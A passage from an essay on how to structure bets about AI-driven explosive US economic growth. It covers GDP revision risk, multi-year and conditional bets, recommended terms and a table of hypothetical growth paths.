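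In a boom, the margin might not be wide enough even for the first two months of revisions. Fixler and colleagues found unusually large revisions during the recovery from the dot-com bust and at the start of both the 2008 recession and the pandemic. Growth of 15 percent would be at least as unusual as those periods. If revisions were three times their normal size, a first estimate of 15.6 percent would have about a one in six chance of falling below 15 percent by the third estimate, after the bet was over.

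The rule that "any BEA release" can settle the bet also slightly favours MacAskill's side. In its latest annual update, the BEA (2026) revised its figures for the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026. Suppose a quarter in 2030 is 14.8 percent above the previous peak, and a later update lowers that peak by 0.7 percent. Growth becomes 15.6 percent and MacAskill's side wins. An update in the opposite direction could not reverse a win, because the bet would already be settled.

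The BEA doesn't always publish a third estimate of GDP. After the 2025 government shutdown, it published only two estimates for the third quarter and called the second the equivalent of a third estimate (BEA, 2025). That would have been enough for most bettors, but the BEA might not name an equivalent next time.

### One year or several, one country or the world

Bettors could add a three-year growth test to reward a long acceleration as well as a short jump. The test could require income per head to be at least one third above the highest level it had reached by three years earlier, which takes growth of about 10 percent a year. The gradual path described earlier, with growth of 10, 12 and 14 percent from 2031 to 2033, would pass because income rises by 40 percent, while the jump path would fail because income rises by only 15 percent.

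Longer tests are also less sensitive to revisions. According to Apricitas, the 2023 update raised total US growth since the start of 2019 from 5.6 to 6.3 percent, or by roughly 0.15 points a year, which is less than half the average revision for a single year. But a three-year test does not rule out growth caused by a long war. US output per head rose by almost 60 percent from 1940 to 1943.

In a level test like Karnofsky's, the threshold has to suit the deadline. If the deadline were 40 years instead of 20, growth of 3 percent a year would raise world output to 3.3 times its starting level, so a modest acceleration would be enough to win. A three-year test avoids this problem because its baseline moves forward.

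A world test would count a boom that began in China, which the US test would miss. But world figures come out only once a year. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* accepts any of three sources, so it effectively uses the highest figure, which favours Barnett. US data are better for the main bet, and people who expect the boom to start elsewhere can make a separate bet.

A judge should decide only questions that official data can't settle, such as what to do when an agency changes a series. Caplan named three backup judges in order of priority, starting with Alex Tabarrok, so someone should be available to decide. But Caplan chose all three himself, and it would be fairer for each side to name one judge and for those two to choose a third.

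### Several thresholds and dates

Bets on several dates show when people expect a boom, as well as how likely they think it is. Traders on Barnett's Manifold question put the chance of 30 percent growth before 2043 at 45 percent, and traders on a companion question put the chance before 2040 at 36 percent. Together, the prices imply a 9 percent chance that world growth first passes 30 percent in 2040, 2041 or 2042.

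Lower thresholds can reveal disagreements sooner. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett's median date for US growth above 5 percent was between 2035 and 2040, while Erdil's was between 2055 and 2060. They could have bet at even odds on whether growth would exceed 5 percent by 2047, and each would have expected to win. Erdil has since given 2040 as his median date for full automation, so the gap has probably narrowed.

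A 5 percent threshold is too low to test for explosive growth because it is within Moll and Imas's baseline. An 8 percent threshold would fall between that baseline and Amodei's range.

### Bets that depend on what AI can do

Two people can give MacAskill the same chance of winning for opposite reasons. One might see an 80 percent chance that AI becomes capable enough, but only a 19 percent chance that it then produces the boom in time. Another might put those chances at 30 percent and 50 percent. Both arrive at about 15 percent, so they can't use the existing bet to wager on their disagreement.

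A conditional bet would show how their views differ. They could bet on 15 percent growth by 2033 but return the stakes if AI didn't pass an agreed test by the end of 2029. The first person would put the chance of that growth, if AI passed, at about 19 percent, and the second at about 50 percent. They could also bet on whether AI would pass the test.

Conditional bets would suit the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who disagreed mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. They would also have suited Besiroglu and Clancy. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth after AI automates most tasks at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. If Besiroglu had staked $40 on explosive growth against Clancy's $60 in such a bet, each would have expected to gain $25, assuming Clancy put the chance at 15 percent.

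The hard part is choosing the test of AI's abilities. Companies can train their models on a published test, and if the test is easy, most systems will soon score too well to be told apart. A better test would use paid jobs that take an experienced person about five days, drawn from many occupations and kept secret until the test date. An independent evaluator would check whether clients accepted at least 90 percent of the AI's work and whether it cost less than human work.

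Other side bets could test steps such as adoption. An AI Frontiers article reported in May 2026, citing Census Bureau data, that fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors had adopted AI. It suggested watching whether AI use spread into regulated sectors such as health care. A bet on adoption by hospitals could show whether regulation was holding AI back. The article also suggested tracking research through patents per dollar spent and success rates in clinical trials, but these would respond too slowly for a bet that ends in 2033.

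### Recommended terms

People making a new bet on US growth could use these terms:

1. Use the BEA's real GDP per capita, measured from the prior peak, and take both figures from the same release. If the series ends, divide real GDP by the population. This avoids most false results from rebounds, new base years and lost data.
2. Score each quarter once, using the latest estimate available 120 days after it ends. This would normally be the third estimate, and it would have worked after the 2025 shutdown. Later updates could not give either side a second chance.
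3. Make separate bets on growth of 8 percent in a year, growth of 15 percent in a year and growth of one third over three years. Give each a deadline of 2033 and another of 2040, with separate odds for all six bets.
4. If one-year growth ends up within a point of the threshold, divide the money in proportion. For a 15 percent threshold, the fast-growth side would get nothing at 14 percent, half the pot at 15 and all of it at 16. With $50,000 in the pot, a revision of 0.2 points would then move $5,000 instead of possibly deciding who gets everything.
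5. Cancel any open bets if defence spending passes 10 percent of GDP. This could cancel a real AI boom, but otherwise a major war could decide all six bets.
6. Choose the arbiters before the bet starts, while neither side knows which of them would favour it.
7. Pay in shares of a broad fund with dividends reinvested, so that the prize is more likely to keep its value relative to incomes in a boom. Settle each bet as soon as its result is known, so that the sceptic can collect on the earlier deadline without waiting until 2040.
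8. Add a side bet on whether AI passes the test of paid work by the end of 2029, and another on 15 percent growth by 2033 that counts only if it does. The first tests beliefs about AI and the second tests beliefs about the economy.

The next table shows how the fast-growth side would do on four invented paths. The gradual path continues with 16 percent growth in 2034. In the late boom, growth stays at 2 percent until the end of 2033 and then runs at 20 percent for three years.

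| Bet | Steady 5% | Gradual path | Jump path | Late boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% in a year by 2033 | loses | wins | wins | loses |
| 15% in a year by 2033 | loses | loses | gets half | loses |
| One third in three years by 2033 | loses | wins | loses | loses |
| 8% in a year by 2040 | loses | wins | wins | wins |
| 15% in a year by 2040 | loses | wins | gets half | wins |
| One third in three years by 2040 | loses | wins | loses | wins |

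The six bets would have a different set of results on each path, so together they would show roughly what had happened to the economy. The fast-growth side would win under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* only on the jump path, which leaves people poorest by 2040.

Six bets and two side bets may be more than most people want to negotiate. The 2026 bettors could keep their existing bet and add only the three-year test with a 2040 deadline. Together, the two bets would distinguish every pair of these four paths except the gradual path and the late boom.
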